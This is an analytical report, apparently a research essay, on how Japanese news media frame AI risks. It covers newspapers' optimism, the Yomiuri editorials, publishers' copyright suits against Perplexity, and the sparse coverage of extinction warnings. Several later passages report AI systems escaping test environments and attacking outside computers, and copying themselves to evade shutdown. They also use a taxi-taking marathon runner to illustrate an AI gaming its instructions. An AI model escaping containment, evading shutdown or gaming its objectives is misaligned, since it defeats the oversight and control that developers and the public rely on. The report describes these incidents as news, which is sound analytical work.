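If Japanese newspapers are positive about most new technology, their optimism about AI needs no explanation specific to AI. The best available check on whether they are is *Comparative analysis of media coverage concerning the social implications*, by Takeda, Komata and colleagues (2025). They coded a random sample of 1,805 of the 37,009 articles they collected on three life sciences, published between 1979 and 2020 in the Asahi, Mainichi, Yomiuri and Nikkei. Their "instrumental" frame presents a technology as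 a useful tool that will bring economic benefits or solve social problems, so it overlaps heavily with the opportunity frame. An article could have more than one frame.

| Frame (share of sampled articles) | Genetic modification | Regenerative medicine | Brain science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental: a useful tool | 42% | 57% | 51% |
| Governance: rules and ethics | 40% | 38% | 13% |
| Danger or uncertainty | 21% | 2% | 3% |
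| Trust in science | 6% | 12% | 18% |
| Competition between nations | 5% | 6% | 4% |
| Progress that nobody can stop | 3% | 2% | 4% |

Two coders agreed well on the instrumental frame in a test on 200 articles. The percentages describe overall coverage less precisely, because the team took at most 100 articles per technology from each period, which gives too much weight to periods with little coverage.

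The instrumental frame came first for all three technologies. Takeda and colleagues also cite a study by Hao and Hibino of 105 Japanese and Chinese news articles on brain-machine interfaces, devices that connect the brain to a computer, in which positive frames dominated in both countries. Upbeat coverage of AI would therefore match how Japanese newspapers have treated other new technologies, and an explanation specific to robots or AI would be incomplete.

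The results for regenerative medicine also suggest that an article can promote a technology and call for regulation at the same time. A typical article described the treatments as useful, argued that Japan should lead the international competition and called for suitable rules so that the work could go ahead. Editorial writers who call for AI regulation may likewise want the technology to succeed.

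Genetic modification is the main exception to the optimism. Between 1997 and 2002, during a dispute over the safety of modified food, only 23% of the sampled articles presented the technology as a useful tool, while 45% were about governance and 24% about danger. Regenerative medicine had a shorter crisis in 2014, when researchers at a Japanese institute turned out to have published false results about a supposed new way of making stem cells. Trust in science featured in 42% of that year's sampled articles, up from 4% in the preceding period, and fell back to 3% afterwards. Newspapers that usually welcomed new technology became much more critical when reporting on a domestic food-safety dispute or research scandal.

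## Which dangers of AI do Japanese news organisations stress?

Japanese news organisations have criticised AI, and the government's handling of it, over dangers short of human extinction: fraud, false information, sexual images, job losses and the copying of their own articles. No study appears to count how often Japanese news mentions each of these dangers, so the evidence comes from editorials, public statements and court cases.

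### The Yomiuri on "downplayed" risks

In October 2025, The Yomiuri Shimbun asked in an editorial whether the government was downplaying AI risks. The government had just drawn up the outline of its AI Basic Plan, in which officials proposed to train specialists, help companies expand abroad and tie AI development to economic growth. Officials were also worried that few people used AI. According to Cabinet Office figures, 27% of people in Japan had used AI services, compared with 69% in the United States and 81% in China. To increase use, the government planned to use AI itself and encourage everyone else to try it.

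In its editorial, the Yomiuri understood why the government was in a hurry. During the pandemic, officials had handled relief payments by hand, and critics called the delays a "digital defeat". But the newspaper called a policy of pure promotion "far too simplistic" and listed the harm AI was already doing. Fraudsters were using AI to fake advertisements in which celebrities recommended investments, and elderly people were losing large sums. Other people were turning photographs of children into sexual images and spreading them online. The government acknowledged in its outline that many people felt uneasy about AI, but the Yomiuri found too few concrete measures in it to deal with the causes.

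The newspaper also expected slower harms. It said that people who rely too much on AI would become less creative and less able to think, and that AI would eventually "replace humans and take over many services". The quoted phrase refers to unemployment rather than machines seizing power, since the newspaper asks in the next sentence who would want to live in a society where large numbers of people lose their jobs to AI.

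The Yomiuri wanted the government to regulate the creation of fake images, through a new law or another revision of the Copyright Law. It suggested, in the form of a question, that the 2018 revision of that law might be a major cause of the fraud and the sexual images, because it let developers train AI on copyrighted works without permission. This is the weakest step in the argument, because someone who fakes a celebrity's endorsement is mainly abusing that person's face and reputation, and can do so with a model trained in another country. Stricter Japanese rules on training would probably prevent few of these crimes. They would help newspapers, however, and the Yomiuri had sued an AI company for copyright infringement two months earlier, a lawsuit the editorial did not mention.

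Two other Yomiuri editorials take a similar position. The Japan News' *AI Bill* (2025), published in March, welcomed the government's move towards legislation but complained that development still came first. The Japan News' *Generative AI Proposals* (2025), published in December, promoted the newspaper's own proposals. It again raised fraud and false information, but also called on Japan to lead in developing AI, with high ethical standards. The Yomiuri wants a strong domestic AI industry as well as stricter rules.

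The government did add some measures on risk. A draft of the plan would double the staff of the government's AI safety body, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025). In the final version, ministers promised "reliable AI" and a balance between innovation and risk management, Jiji Press reported in *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI* (2025). Six months later they released a draft revision that gave more attention to AI-enabled cyberattacks and to cooperation with other countries on misuse, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks*. There is no evidence that the editorials led to these measures.

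It is unclear how typical the Yomiuri is, because there seems to be no published comparison of what the Asahi, Mainichi, Nikkei and Sankei wrote about the plan. Fukumoto and colleagues analysed editorials on the European Union's AI law, and these suggest that other newspapers also support regulation. But a newspaper may find it easier to praise strict rules in Europe than to demand them in Japan, where Japanese companies would have to follow them.

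### The Yomiuri and NTT statement of 2024

The Yomiuri group had used much more dramatic language in April 2024, in a joint statement with NTT, Japan's largest telecommunications company. NTT's *Joint Proposal on Shaping Generative AI* (2024) warns that, in the worst case, "democracy and social order could collapse, resulting in wars". Two researchers at a Keio University centre, Tatsuhiko Yamamoto and Tatsuya Kurosaka, ran the project's secretariat.

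The two companies' first concern is reliability. Generative AI writes fluently, but nobody can fully guarantee that what it writes is accurate. The companies say that it "lies with confidence" and that people are "easily fooled".

Another argument is that fewer people will have a reason to check information carefully if AI systems use the results without giving anything in return. Journalists and academics do this work partly because they receive payment or some other reward for it.

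Yomiuri and NTT were also concerned about the attention economy, the online business of competing for people's attention to make money. A false or shocking post can hold attention better than an accurate one, so this business already damages public debate. The companies feared that generative AI would make the problem worse. Malicious information would drive out good information, people would stop trusting one another, and social unrest would follow. They also argued that the attention economy had already harmed people's autonomy and dignity by interfering with their ability to make up their own minds.

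The last step, from distrust to war, is the least developed. The companies did not say who would fight whom, give a historical example or estimate how likely war was.

Elections and national security worried them most. If society allowed the unconditional use of generative AI in these areas, they wrote, the damage could be "enormous and irreversible". They therefore wanted "hard law", meaning binding rules that the state can enforce, for both. Elsewhere they were willing to start with voluntary rules, because legislation takes time and the technology changes quickly. Their other proposals included:

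- caution about AI in schools, especially during compulsory education;
- copyright protection that rights holders can enforce in practice, without excessive limits on developing and using AI;
- Originator Profile, a technology for showing readers who published a piece of online content;
- a choice of several AI systems of equal standing that keep one another in check, so that nobody has to depend on one.

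Some of the wording resembles warnings about an AI takeover. One heading reads "humans cannot fully control this technology", but the problems listed under it are false answers, bias, offensive output, leaks of users' data and infringement of rights. The phrase "out-of-control" appears several times, mostly to describe the relationship between AI and the attention economy. In the Yomiuri and NTT scenario, the AI has no goals of its own. People are misled, lose faith in each other and their institutions, and eventually go to war.

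The remedies address that problem, and none would limit how capable an AI system may become or require developers to test whether it resists being switched off. The companies also called AI "already indispensable to society" and feared that humanity's productivity might fall if people rejected it altogether.

In the statement, the companies described a catastrophe for society, in which democracy collapses and war follows. This is not existential-risk framing, because they did not predict extinction or a permanent loss of control. The word "irreversible" is the closest the statement comes to such framing.

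Foreign readers saw the most frightening version of the companies' warning. Morris (2024) put the worst case in the headline of an article for the American magazine *Fortune*, *'Social order could collapse, resulting in wars'*, and wrote of "the collapse of society as we know it". Further down, Morris also reported the companies' view that AI was indispensable.

It is hard to identify any direct effect on policy. Parliament passed an AI law in May 2025 without the strict limits on AI in elections and security that Yomiuri and NTT had requested, and the Yomiuri was still asking for firm regulation that October. Another Keio centre, the X Dignity Center, continued the argument in January 2026 with proposals on the role of news organisations in the age of AI. It argued that social media algorithms spread provocative falsehoods because they are designed to hold attention, that generative AI lets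 anyone produce plausible text and video, and that democracy depends on professional reporters who verify facts. It also wanted news organisations to guard against being absorbed into the attention economy themselves.

### The publishers' dispute with AI companies

Both sets of proposals give newspapers an important part in the solution, and newspapers also have money at stake. The Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association (Nihon Shinbun Kyokai) has campaigned over AI companies' use of news since May 2023. That August, it joined groups representing magazines, books and photographers in a statement complaining that Japan's copyright law was more favourable to AI training than other countries' laws, The Japan Times (2023) reported. Lawyers sometimes call Japan a "machine learning paradise" for the same reason, according to Ota and Sasaki of the law firm Nishimura & Asahi.

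The association objects to two uses of news articles. One is training, in which a developer feeds articles into a model so that it learns from them. Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act generally allows this without permission, except where it would "unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright holder". The other is AI search, or retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up web pages when someone asks a question and writes an answer from them. Article 47-5 permits only minor use of the original work in such an answer, and this permission no longer applies if the website's operator has opted out of automated collection.

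Websites use robots.txt, a short file, to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, what they may not take. The file is only a request, so crawlers can ignore it. The Japan Newspaper Publishers & Editors Association reported in its *Statement on Protecting News Content in Generative AI* (2025) that AI services had cited its members' articles despite such files. It also complained that some companies hide the names of their crawlers, which publishers need to exclude them, and that others may buy the data from someone else. It wants AI companies to obtain consent for both training and search, and a law requiring every data collector to disclose its crawlers' names.

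Google collects pages for ordinary search and AI search together, so a publisher cannot refuse one without refusing the other. In April 2026 the association asked the government for a system that would let publishers opt out of AI search alone, and argued that Google might be abusing its dominant position. Asia News Network's *Japanese newspaper group demands government build system for blocking AI searches* (2026) carried the Yomiuri's account of the demand.

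The commercial fear is "zero-click search", in which people read the AI's summary and never visit the newspaper's site. The association argues that publishers would then have to cut back on reporting, which would weaken the public's right to know and ultimately democracy. AI search also threatens the digital business that most of these publishers still hope to build as they lose print readers. According to the Reuters Institute, 74 of 79 local and national newspapers make less than 5% of their revenue from digital sales.

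All five national newspapers have taken action against Perplexity, an American startup whose service answers questions with summaries of web pages. The timeline comes from the association's April 2026 slides for a government panel on intellectual property.

| Date | News organisations | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | Yomiuri (three group companies) | Lawsuit |
| 26 August 2025 | Asahi and Nikkei | Lawsuit |
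| 1 December 2025 | Mainichi, Sankei and Kyodo | Written protests |
| 1 December 2025 | 48 members of Kyodo | Statement of protest |

The Yomiuri companies are seeking about ¥2.17 billion and allege that Perplexity used more than 100,000 articles, according to The Star's *Yomiuri sues US AI startup over use of articles* (2025). The Asahi and Nikkei want ¥2.2 billion each. They allege that Perplexity copied and stored their articles, ignored robots.txt and damaged their credibility by attributing inaccurate summaries to them, according to *Asahi Shimbun Co. v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, from the law firm Hogan Lovells' tracker. All three newspapers also want the Tokyo District Court to order Perplexity to stop.

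Perplexity disputes the claims. Both lawsuits were still open in May 2026, according to two AI-written summaries in the OECD's incident database, *Japanese Newspapers Sue Perplexity AI for Unauthorized Article Use* (2026) and *Perplexity AI Faces Lawsuit in Japan Over Copyright Infringement* (2026). There is no known ruling in either case.

In July 2026 the Fair Trade Commission began asking some 370 media companies about AI search and the fees they receive for articles, and planned hearings with Google and LY Corporation (Jiji Press' *Japan FTC to Conduct Media Survey over AI Article Use*). In August the government published a code of principles on generative AI and intellectual property, according to the National Diet Library's news service. The association had supported the draft but doubted that foreign companies would follow it, because it carried no penalties. Japan's association of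 commercial broadcasters also supported the draft and objected to AI companies training on articles behind paywalls.

### Does self-interest steer the coverage?

There are good reasons to suspect that publishers' business interests influence which dangers they stress. Shiro Nakamura chairs both the Asahi and the publishers' association, and in November 2025 he told foreign correspondents that generative AI threatened the integrity of journalism and its business, according to The Japan Times (2025). A newspaper that is suing an AI company also has a motive to present copyright as a matter of public safety, and the Yomiuri's attempt to link fraud to the 2018 copyright revision looks like an example. Stressing misinformation also suits publishers, because they sell verified news, which is the natural remedy when people don't know what to believe.

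A danger can be real even if news organisations have a motive to stress it. The *Report on the Specific Influence on AI Safety* (2025), which a security company researched for the government's Japan AI Safety Institute, covers twelve topics. They include misinformation and intellectual property, as well as cyberattacks, obscene images, biased output, job losses, leaks of confidential information and emotional dependence on chatbots. The list partly depends on the press, because about 70% of the examples in the preliminary research came from news reports. The researchers also used academic studies and interviewed ten organisations.

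Some of those news reports are evidence against a purely commercial explanation. The institute's account of emotional dependence cites a Yomiuri article about a British man who exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a chatbot before trying to kill Queen Elizabeth in 2021. It also cites an NHK report on a Belgian man who killed himself after talking to a chatbot for six weeks. Neither story helps a publisher win a copyright case. The same is true of the faked celebrity advertisements and sexual images of children mentioned in the Yomiuri's editorial, although its writers then bring in the Copyright Law.

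Newspapers probably give copyright more prominence because they have a commercial interest in it, and the same may be true of misinformation. Measuring the effect would require comparing their coverage before and after the lawsuits, ideally with NHK's as a control, since the fee-funded broadcaster depends much less on clicks. No such study seems to exist.

The same interest does not explain the scarcity of extinction warnings well, because publishers who want the state to restrain AI companies could use those warnings to support their case. American news organisations are also fighting AI companies over the use of their work, as The Japan Times noted in its report on the Asahi and Nikkei lawsuit, yet warnings about human extinction have been prominent in the American press.

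## How rare is existential risk in Japanese news, and did 2026 change that?

No published study appears to have measured what share of Japanese AI coverage mentions human extinction or a permanent loss of control. The claim that such coverage is scarce rests on general impressions and on studies that measured something else. Individual articles show that the idea did reach Japanese audiences in September 2026, sometimes with "human extinction" in the headline, but most of the people quoted were foreign.

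A count of articles on existential risk should be possible, since Kawashima used the newspapers' own databases to count AI articles back to 1956. Choosing the search words is the hard part.

### The words for extinction

On 8 September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI system Claude. He warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Japanese outlets described his warning, and others that month, in several ways.

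The bluntest term is 人類滅亡 (*jinrui metsubō*, "human extinction"). The television network TBS used it in the headline *「AI開発競争で人類滅亡も」米アンソロピックの研究者が退職* (TBS, 2026), and the Japanese Communist Party's daily, Akahata, used it in *「超知能」ＡＩが“人類滅亡招く”* (Akahata, 2026). *Metsubō* is also the usual word for the fall of a dynasty or an empire, and 人類滅亡 is common in descriptions of films and games.

A search for 人類滅亡 ("human extinction") would miss *「AIが制御できなくなる」開発者たちが踏み始めたブレーキ* (TV Asahi, 2026), one of the month's articles with the most alarmed tone. It never uses that phrase, but one of its subheadings uses 絶滅 (*zetsumetsu*), the biologists' word for extinction. A search for 絶滅 would find the article, along with stories about using AI to track endangered animals, because "endangered species" in Japanese is 絶滅危惧種.

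Huckins's *AIは人類を滅ぼすのか？* ("Will AI destroy humankind?", 2026), in the Japanese edition of *MIT Technology Review*, uses the verb 滅ぼす ("destroy") instead of the noun.

存亡リスク (*sonbō risuku*, "risk to survival") is closer to the technical term "existential risk". *Sonbō* combines the characters for existing and perishing. In *AIは「人類の制御を超えて暴走しかねない」* (J-CAST, 2026), the news site J-CAST used *sonbō* without *risuku*, describing a crisis that concerns 人類の存亡, "the survival of humanity". A search for 存亡リスク would not match that phrase.

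The last two words are broader. 超知能 (*chōchinō*, "superintelligence") refers to a technology, whether the writer fears it or wants to invest in it. *アンソロピックCEO、AI開発の減速呼びかけ アルトマン氏とマスク氏も同意* (2026), from AFPBB News, the Japanese-language service of the French news agency AFP, opens with growing concern about superintelligence. But SoftBank's Masayoshi Son has made building it a company goal, so a search for the word also returns business news.

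暴走 (*bōsō*, "running out of control") is even broader. TBS used it to introduce a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI system escaped from a test environment and attacked another company's computers. TV Asahi wrote that AI's *bōsō* had "already become reality", referring to incidents of this kind, and then used the same word for a future in which people can no longer keep up with AI.

### How search words change the result

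In an invented example, a newspaper publishes 1,000 articles containing "AI" in one month. A researcher reads them all and finds that 30, or 3%, discuss extinction or a permanent loss of control. A colleague tries to get the same answer by searching.

| Search words | Articles found | Share of the 1,000 | Relevant articles among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 存亡リスク | 1 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 人類滅亡 | 8 | 0.8% | 6 |
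| 人類滅亡 or 絶滅 | 20 | 2.0% | 14 |
| 超知能 | 25 | 2.5% | 12 |
| 暴走 | 60 | 6.0% | 15 |
| Any of these words | 90 | 9.0% | 26 |

The colleague could report any figure from 0.1% to 9% for the same month of the same newspaper. The search for 超知能 comes closest to the true 3%, but only because the 13 irrelevant articles it returns happen to nearly offset the 18 relevant ones it misses.

Two measures separate these errors:

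precision = relevant articles found / all articles found

recall = relevant articles found / all relevant articles

Six of the eight results for 人類滅亡 are relevant (75% precision), but the search finds only six of the 30 relevant items (20% recall). For 暴走, precision is 25% and recall is 50%. Combining the results for all the words gives 87% recall but only 29% precision.

A sensible method is to search for all the words and then read the results. In the example, that means reading 90 articles and keeping 26. The other four relevant articles are among the 910 that the search did not find. It is hard to estimate how many relevant articles a search has missed when they are rare. If the colleague checks a random sample of 100 of the 910, there is a 63% chance that it contains none of the four.

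The share also depends on the total number of articles. Suppose only 400 of the 1,000 articles spell out 人工知能 ("artificial intelligence"), the term Kawashima searched for, and those 400 include 20 of the 30 relevant articles. The share is then 5% instead of 3%.

If reporters switch from writing about a "crisis of survival" to writing 人類滅亡, a search for 人類滅亡 will show a surge even if they publish no more articles on the subject. The total amount of AI news also changes, so extinction articles could double in number while their share falls. To find out whether 2026 was different, a researcher would have to run the same broad search for every month since at least 2022 and read the results.

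### The statements of 2023 and 2025

Two earlier warnings would make good comparisons. In one of them, published on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, stated in a single sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

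There seems to be no published record of how the five national newspapers and NHK covered the statement, or of whether any of them wrote an editorial about it. They may all have reported it. The Asahi did publish an interview with Hinton that year, which appears in Chen and Hodošček's study.

The 2023 statement is an unusually easy test of coverage, because a reporter can hardly describe it without mentioning extinction. A researcher would only need to find the articles about it and note their length and position. Nine days before the statement, Japan had finished hosting the G7 summit in Hiroshima, where leaders agreed to start talks on generative AI. That gave Japanese newsrooms a reason to be interested, so a national newspaper that didn't cover the statement would have chosen not to.

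On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another American non-profit, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed again, joined by Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. A short preamble listed extinction as one of several concerns, after economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom and control, but the call itself did not use the word. A reporter could therefore describe the call accurately without mentioning extinction, and articles that did so would be good evidence of a framing choice.

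Its coverage in the national newspapers and on NHK is also undocumented. Sparse coverage would be hard to interpret, because the Japanese parliament had elected Sanae Takaichi as the country's first female prime minister the day before, which must have left little room for other news. The Yomiuri's editorial on "downplayed" AI risks appeared the same month, but it responded to the government's AI plan.

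### The warnings of September 2026

The September story began before Coxon resigned. On 7 September the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, warned that AI could endanger humanity's survival and urged governments and companies to act. Taku Yamazoe, a Communist member of Japan's upper house, shared a news report of the warning on X and called for a debate on international regulation. J-CAST published an article about the post the next day.

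Coxon's announcement followed on 8 September. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems behave as intended, supported him the same day. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, reported the warnings for the American news site Axios on 9 September. Japanese coverage came soon after, from TBS in a short report on 10 September and from Akahata on the 11th.

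The two Japanese reports are similar. TBS quoted Coxon as writing that AI developers seriously believe AI could wipe out humanity by the end of the 2020s. It also quoted OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, who wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to stop feuding and coordinate the pace of development. It then listed recent incidents, including Anthropic's disclosure that one of its models had broken into an outside system during a test in January.

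Akahata began with a stronger claim, that Coxon had warned superintelligence would cause human extinction by the end of the 2020s. Further down, it quoted him more exactly as saying that developers feel AI *could* kill everyone by then. The article has no byline and credits no news agency. Like AFP, it describes Hubinger in general terms as an Anthropic executive responsible for safety, and it includes much of the same information. These similarities are only weak evidence that Akahata worked from agency copy, because all these reports drew on the same public posts.

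AFP's version, published in South Korea by The Korea Times as *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), gave readers more information for judging the company. It mentioned that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and that in February it had dropped a pledge to halt development if it failed to control the risks. Neither TBS nor Akahata included these facts.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. AFPBB News reported this in Japanese the next day. Akahata reported it on 15 September in *ＡＩ開発 減速呼び掛け* (2026), with a subheading about AI exceeding human control.

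TV Asahi's article, also from 15 September, went furthest. Its New York bureau chief, 親松聖, reported Amodei's prediction that AI might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months, and Coxon's fear that AI could drive humanity to extinction. The article explained the danger that each generation of AI helps to build a more capable one, until people can no longer keep up. It also explained that slowing down is difficult because a company that holds back alone may lose to its competitors, and a country may lose to China, which is why President Trump had answered that he was more worried about losing the race. 親松 then gave the opinion, in the network's own article, that it was time to brake and buy time.

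Two magazines published translations from their American parent editions. Croucher's *AIの暴走を恐れる企業も競争から降りられない* (2026), in Newsweek Japan, compared AI developers to the physicists who built the atomic bomb, some of whom feared that a test might set off a chain reaction and destroy the world. It also included a third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, who wanted his work to make human extinction less likely. Editors in Tokyo replaced the original English title, *AI's Oppenheimer Dilemma Has Arrived*, with a much longer headline that includes both 暴走 and 人類滅亡 and calls the prospect of extinction increasingly real. The next part of the article is more cautious, and its heading describes risk forecasts as mere guesses.

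In *MIT Technology Review*, Huckins and a colleague answered questions from American subscribers, beginning with "Am I going to die?" Huckins thought it unlikely that AI would kill everyone, but found it unsettling that people who predict doom had so often been right about AI's abilities. The colleague said it would not happen. Both answers count as existential-risk framing.

The table lists where the main items came from and whom they quoted or cited. The items are not a random sample, so their proportions are not reliable estimates for Japanese coverage as a whole.

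| Outlet | Date, 2026 | Origin | People quoted or cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-CAST | 8 September | own staff | Yamazoe, Türk |
| TBS | 10 September | own report | Coxon, Schulman |
| Akahata | 11 September | unsigned, no agency credit | Coxon, Hubinger |
| AFPBB News | 13 September | agency news in Japanese | Amodei, Altman, Musk |
| TV Asahi | 15 September | own staff, New York | Amodei, Coxon, Trump |
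| Newsweek Japan | 16 September | translation | Coxon, Hubinger, Marks |
| MIT Technology Review Japan | 23 September | translation | two American journalists |
| Japan Today (in English) | 24 September | Reuters | Amodei, Altman, Bengio, Clément Delangue, Trump |
| News On Japan (in English) | 14 October | summary of Japanese television | Yoichi Onishi, Ranmaru Kishitani |

None of these items comes from the five national newspapers or NHK. Those outlets probably reported the warnings too, since two commercial networks treated the warnings as ordinary foreign news, but how prominently is not documented. The TV Asahi and TBS articles don't show how the Asahi and Mainichi newspapers covered the warnings.

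### The UN Security Council and the Akahata editorial

On 23 September France convened a UN Security Council meeting on AI. Japan Today ran a Reuters report, *AI leaders warn U.N. of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, which quoted Amodei telling the Council that badly managed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole". Bengio called the dangers "real and imminent". Delangue, whose company Hugging Face had been attacked by the escaped OpenAI system, told the Council that AI had also helped to fight it off. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

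Reuters quoted no Japanese speaker. Japan's last term on the Council had ended in 2024, so there was no Japanese member to quote.

Akahata's *ＡＩ企業代表「国際基準作りを」* (2026) reported the meeting on 25 September and put the executives' call for international standards in its headline. The only Japanese editorial known to have followed was also in Akahata. On 1 October, *ＡＩと人類の未来* ("AI and the future of humanity"; Akahata, 2026) called an international agreement on AI risks urgent and argued that governments could not leave them unattended for a moment. It wrongly described the September meeting as the Council's first on AI and security; the Council had held one in July 2023.

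The editorial is evidence that a Japanese newsroom took the subject seriously enough to form a position on it. But Akahata is a party newspaper, and it called for international rules three weeks after Yamazoe, one of the party's politicians, did. The two calls are better counted as one party's position than as a sign that concern was spreading through the press. An editorial in the Yomiuri or Nikkei, whose readers include many supporters of the governing party, would be stronger evidence of wider concern. It is not known whether either paper published one.

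### Imported news or Japanese debate?

In most of the September coverage, even in articles by Japanese journalists, the events took place in the United States, the people quoted were Americans or Europeans, and the decisions were up to American companies or the US and Chinese governments. The reports by TBS and TV Asahi do not mention Japan. Japan has organisations that work on AI risk, but neither network quoted one, and neither did Akahata in its report on Coxon.

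That is a normal way to cover foreign news such as an American researcher's resignation, but it limits what viewers can learn. They could find out that some AI developers fear for humanity's survival without hearing whether Japanese scientists agree, what the government thinks, or whether Japan could do anything about it.

The English-language stories on Japan Today are even further from a Japanese debate. In the summer, *Has AI become too powerful to control?* covered the OpenAI system that broke out of its test, so English readers in Japan could read about loss of control before September. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* discussed whether a swarm of AI agents could seize the internet. *Can we shut down AI?*, an AFP story from Paris, is a useful explanation of whether a "kill switch" would work, but it quotes no Japanese people. Experts working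 in Canada, France and Australia told AFP that an operator can stop a system by cutting off its computing power, but that this becomes much harder once the software has copied itself onto other machines. One of them, Jean-Gabriel Ganascia of Sorbonne University, thought the debate encouraged the misleading idea that AI might develop a will of its own.

The October television report is the clearest exception. News On Japan's *Rapid AI Advances Raise Questions Over Safety* summarised it in English on 14 October. The broadcaster was probably TBS, since the main speaker, Yoichi Onishi, works in its Media Technology Division.

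Much of the report was about opportunity, including AI's solution to a mathematical problem that had been open for about 90 years, the use of AI by Japanese game companies such as Capcom and Square Enix, and faster research on proteins. It then turned to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. Ranmaru Kishitani, an education entrepreneur, said that such systems could develop in directions that people cannot predict. Onishi used a marathon to explain how a machine can follow an instruction and still defeat its purpose. A person told to finish first will train harder, but an AI system might take a taxi for part of the course.

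Here two Japanese speakers explained to a Japanese audience, in their own terms, how control over AI might fail. The report is a borderline case of existential-risk framing, because the summary does not mention human extinction and it is unclear whether the speakers thought a loss of control could be permanent. One speaker worked in broadcasting technology and the other in education, and neither seems to have been there as a specialist in AI safety.

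Yamazoe's post and 親松's argument for slowing down are also Japanese contributions, and all three appeared within about five weeks. They are too few to amount to a national debate, but they show that the subject was no longer confined to translations.

### How newspapers adopted "fake news"

Foreign stories can become domestic ones. Cheng (2023), in *News on Fake News*, studied 1,624 articles about fake news that Japan's four largest national newspapers published from 2016 to 2021. Cheng used semantic network analysis, which finds clusters of words that occur together. For example, a cluster that closely links "Trump" with "election" and "media" suggests a different kind of story from one centered on the internet and society.

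The analysis found two frames. In 2016 and 2017 the newspapers mainly treated fake news as an American political matter involving Trump, the news media and US elections. From 2018 onwards they mostly treated it as a social problem arising from information on the internet, in both Japan and the United States. According to Cheng, the later frame gave readers a more nuanced understanding of the problem.

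The September 2026 coverage of extinction warnings looks like the earlier phase, in that it again features Trump and presents an American story that Japan is watching from outside. If the parallel holds, Japanese newspapers may start to discuss what an uncontrolled AI system would mean for Japan and what its government should do.

Unlike human extinction, though, false information has local cases. It circulates in Japanese, and reporters can find people in Japan who have believed it or been harmed by it. The nearest equivalent for extinction would be an AI system that escaped from a test and damaged a Japanese company or hospital. The newspapers' coverage of genetically modified food turned critical during a domestic safety dispute, so such an incident might change AI coverage more than another warning from San Francisco would, though it might lead only to more articles about cybersecurity.

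The timing offers limited grounds for expecting a change. Fake news took about two years to go from an American story to a Japanese one. If existential risk took as long, counting from September 2026, the shift would come in late 2028. But existential risk has already had more than two years to become a Japanese subject. Japanese readers could find Stephen Hawking's warning in the news in 2014, and more than three years have passed since the extinction statement of May 2023.

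## Does friendly-robot culture explain the scarcity?

The friendly-robot explanation is probably the best known of the four outside Japan. The argument is that people who grew up with helpful machines in comics and cartoons, including newspaper editors, find it hard to take a murderous one seriously. Some of this is true, but surveys do not show that the Japanese consistently like robots more than other people do, and they are unusually pessimistic about AI itself.

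### The case for culture

The argument's two main examples are Astro Boy, a robot child whom the comic artist Osamu Tezuka created in 1951, and Doraemon, a robot cat from the 22nd century who looks after a hapless schoolboy. Foreign reporters often asked Tezuka why Japan's robot industry was so advanced, and he told them that robots suited the Japanese way of thinking. He wrote that since ancient times the Japanese had seen a personality in mountains, rivers and plants and had loved them as equals, so they could do the same for a mechanical doll, even though they knew it was lifeless. 孫 (2021) quotes this answer in *近現代日本の大衆文化における「ロボット」の表現研究*, a doctoral thesis on robots in Japanese popular culture.

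*Who's losing sleep at the prospect of AIs going rogue* (2022), a post on the blog New Savanna, draws on two other well-known supporters of the idea. Frederik Schodt, an American writer on Japanese comics, described in *Inside the Robot Kingdom* (1988) how early factories held Shinto ceremonies to welcome a new robot to the assembly line. Joi Ito, a Japanese entrepreneur who used to run the MIT Media Lab, wrote in *Why Westerners Fear Robots and the Japanese Do Not* that the Japanese do not fear their "new robot overlords" and are "kind of looking forward to them". He attributed Western fear partly to religion and partly to slavery. Slave owners feared being overthrown, and Ito suspected that their descendants had transferred this fear to robots. He added that Japan had forms of slavery too, but never on an industrial scale.

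*Does Japan really have robot mania* (MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho, 2008) sets out the religious argument more fully. Shinto, Japan's original religion, grew out of animism, the belief that spirits can inhabit objects. If a stone or a tree can have a spirit, so can a robot. Buddhists hold that nothing, including a person, has a fixed self, and the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori has proposed that robots could attain their Buddha-nature. The neo-Confucian philosophy popular among the samurai drew no line between mind and matter.

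Judaism, Christianity and Islam, on the other hand, forbid idols. The Bible also teaches that God made man in his own image, so an engineer who builds a humanlike machine can seem to usurp God's role. Makoto Nishimura, a Japanese robotics pioneer, saw no such problem. He wrote in 1928 that if humans are the children of nature, artificial humans are its grandchildren.

MacDorman and colleagues also describe four blows to human pride. Copernicus showed that the Earth is not the centre of the universe, Darwin showed that humans are one animal among many, Freud argued that reason does not fully control the mind, and the fourth blow comes from intelligent machines. They argue that all four hurt most in cultures that had set humans apart from the rest of nature, which Buddhists and neo-Confucians had not done. Frédéric Kaplan, who worked on Sony's robot dog AIBO, argued in a 2004 article that Westerners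 work out what is special about humans by comparing themselves with machines, so they have to reconsider whenever machines learn something new.

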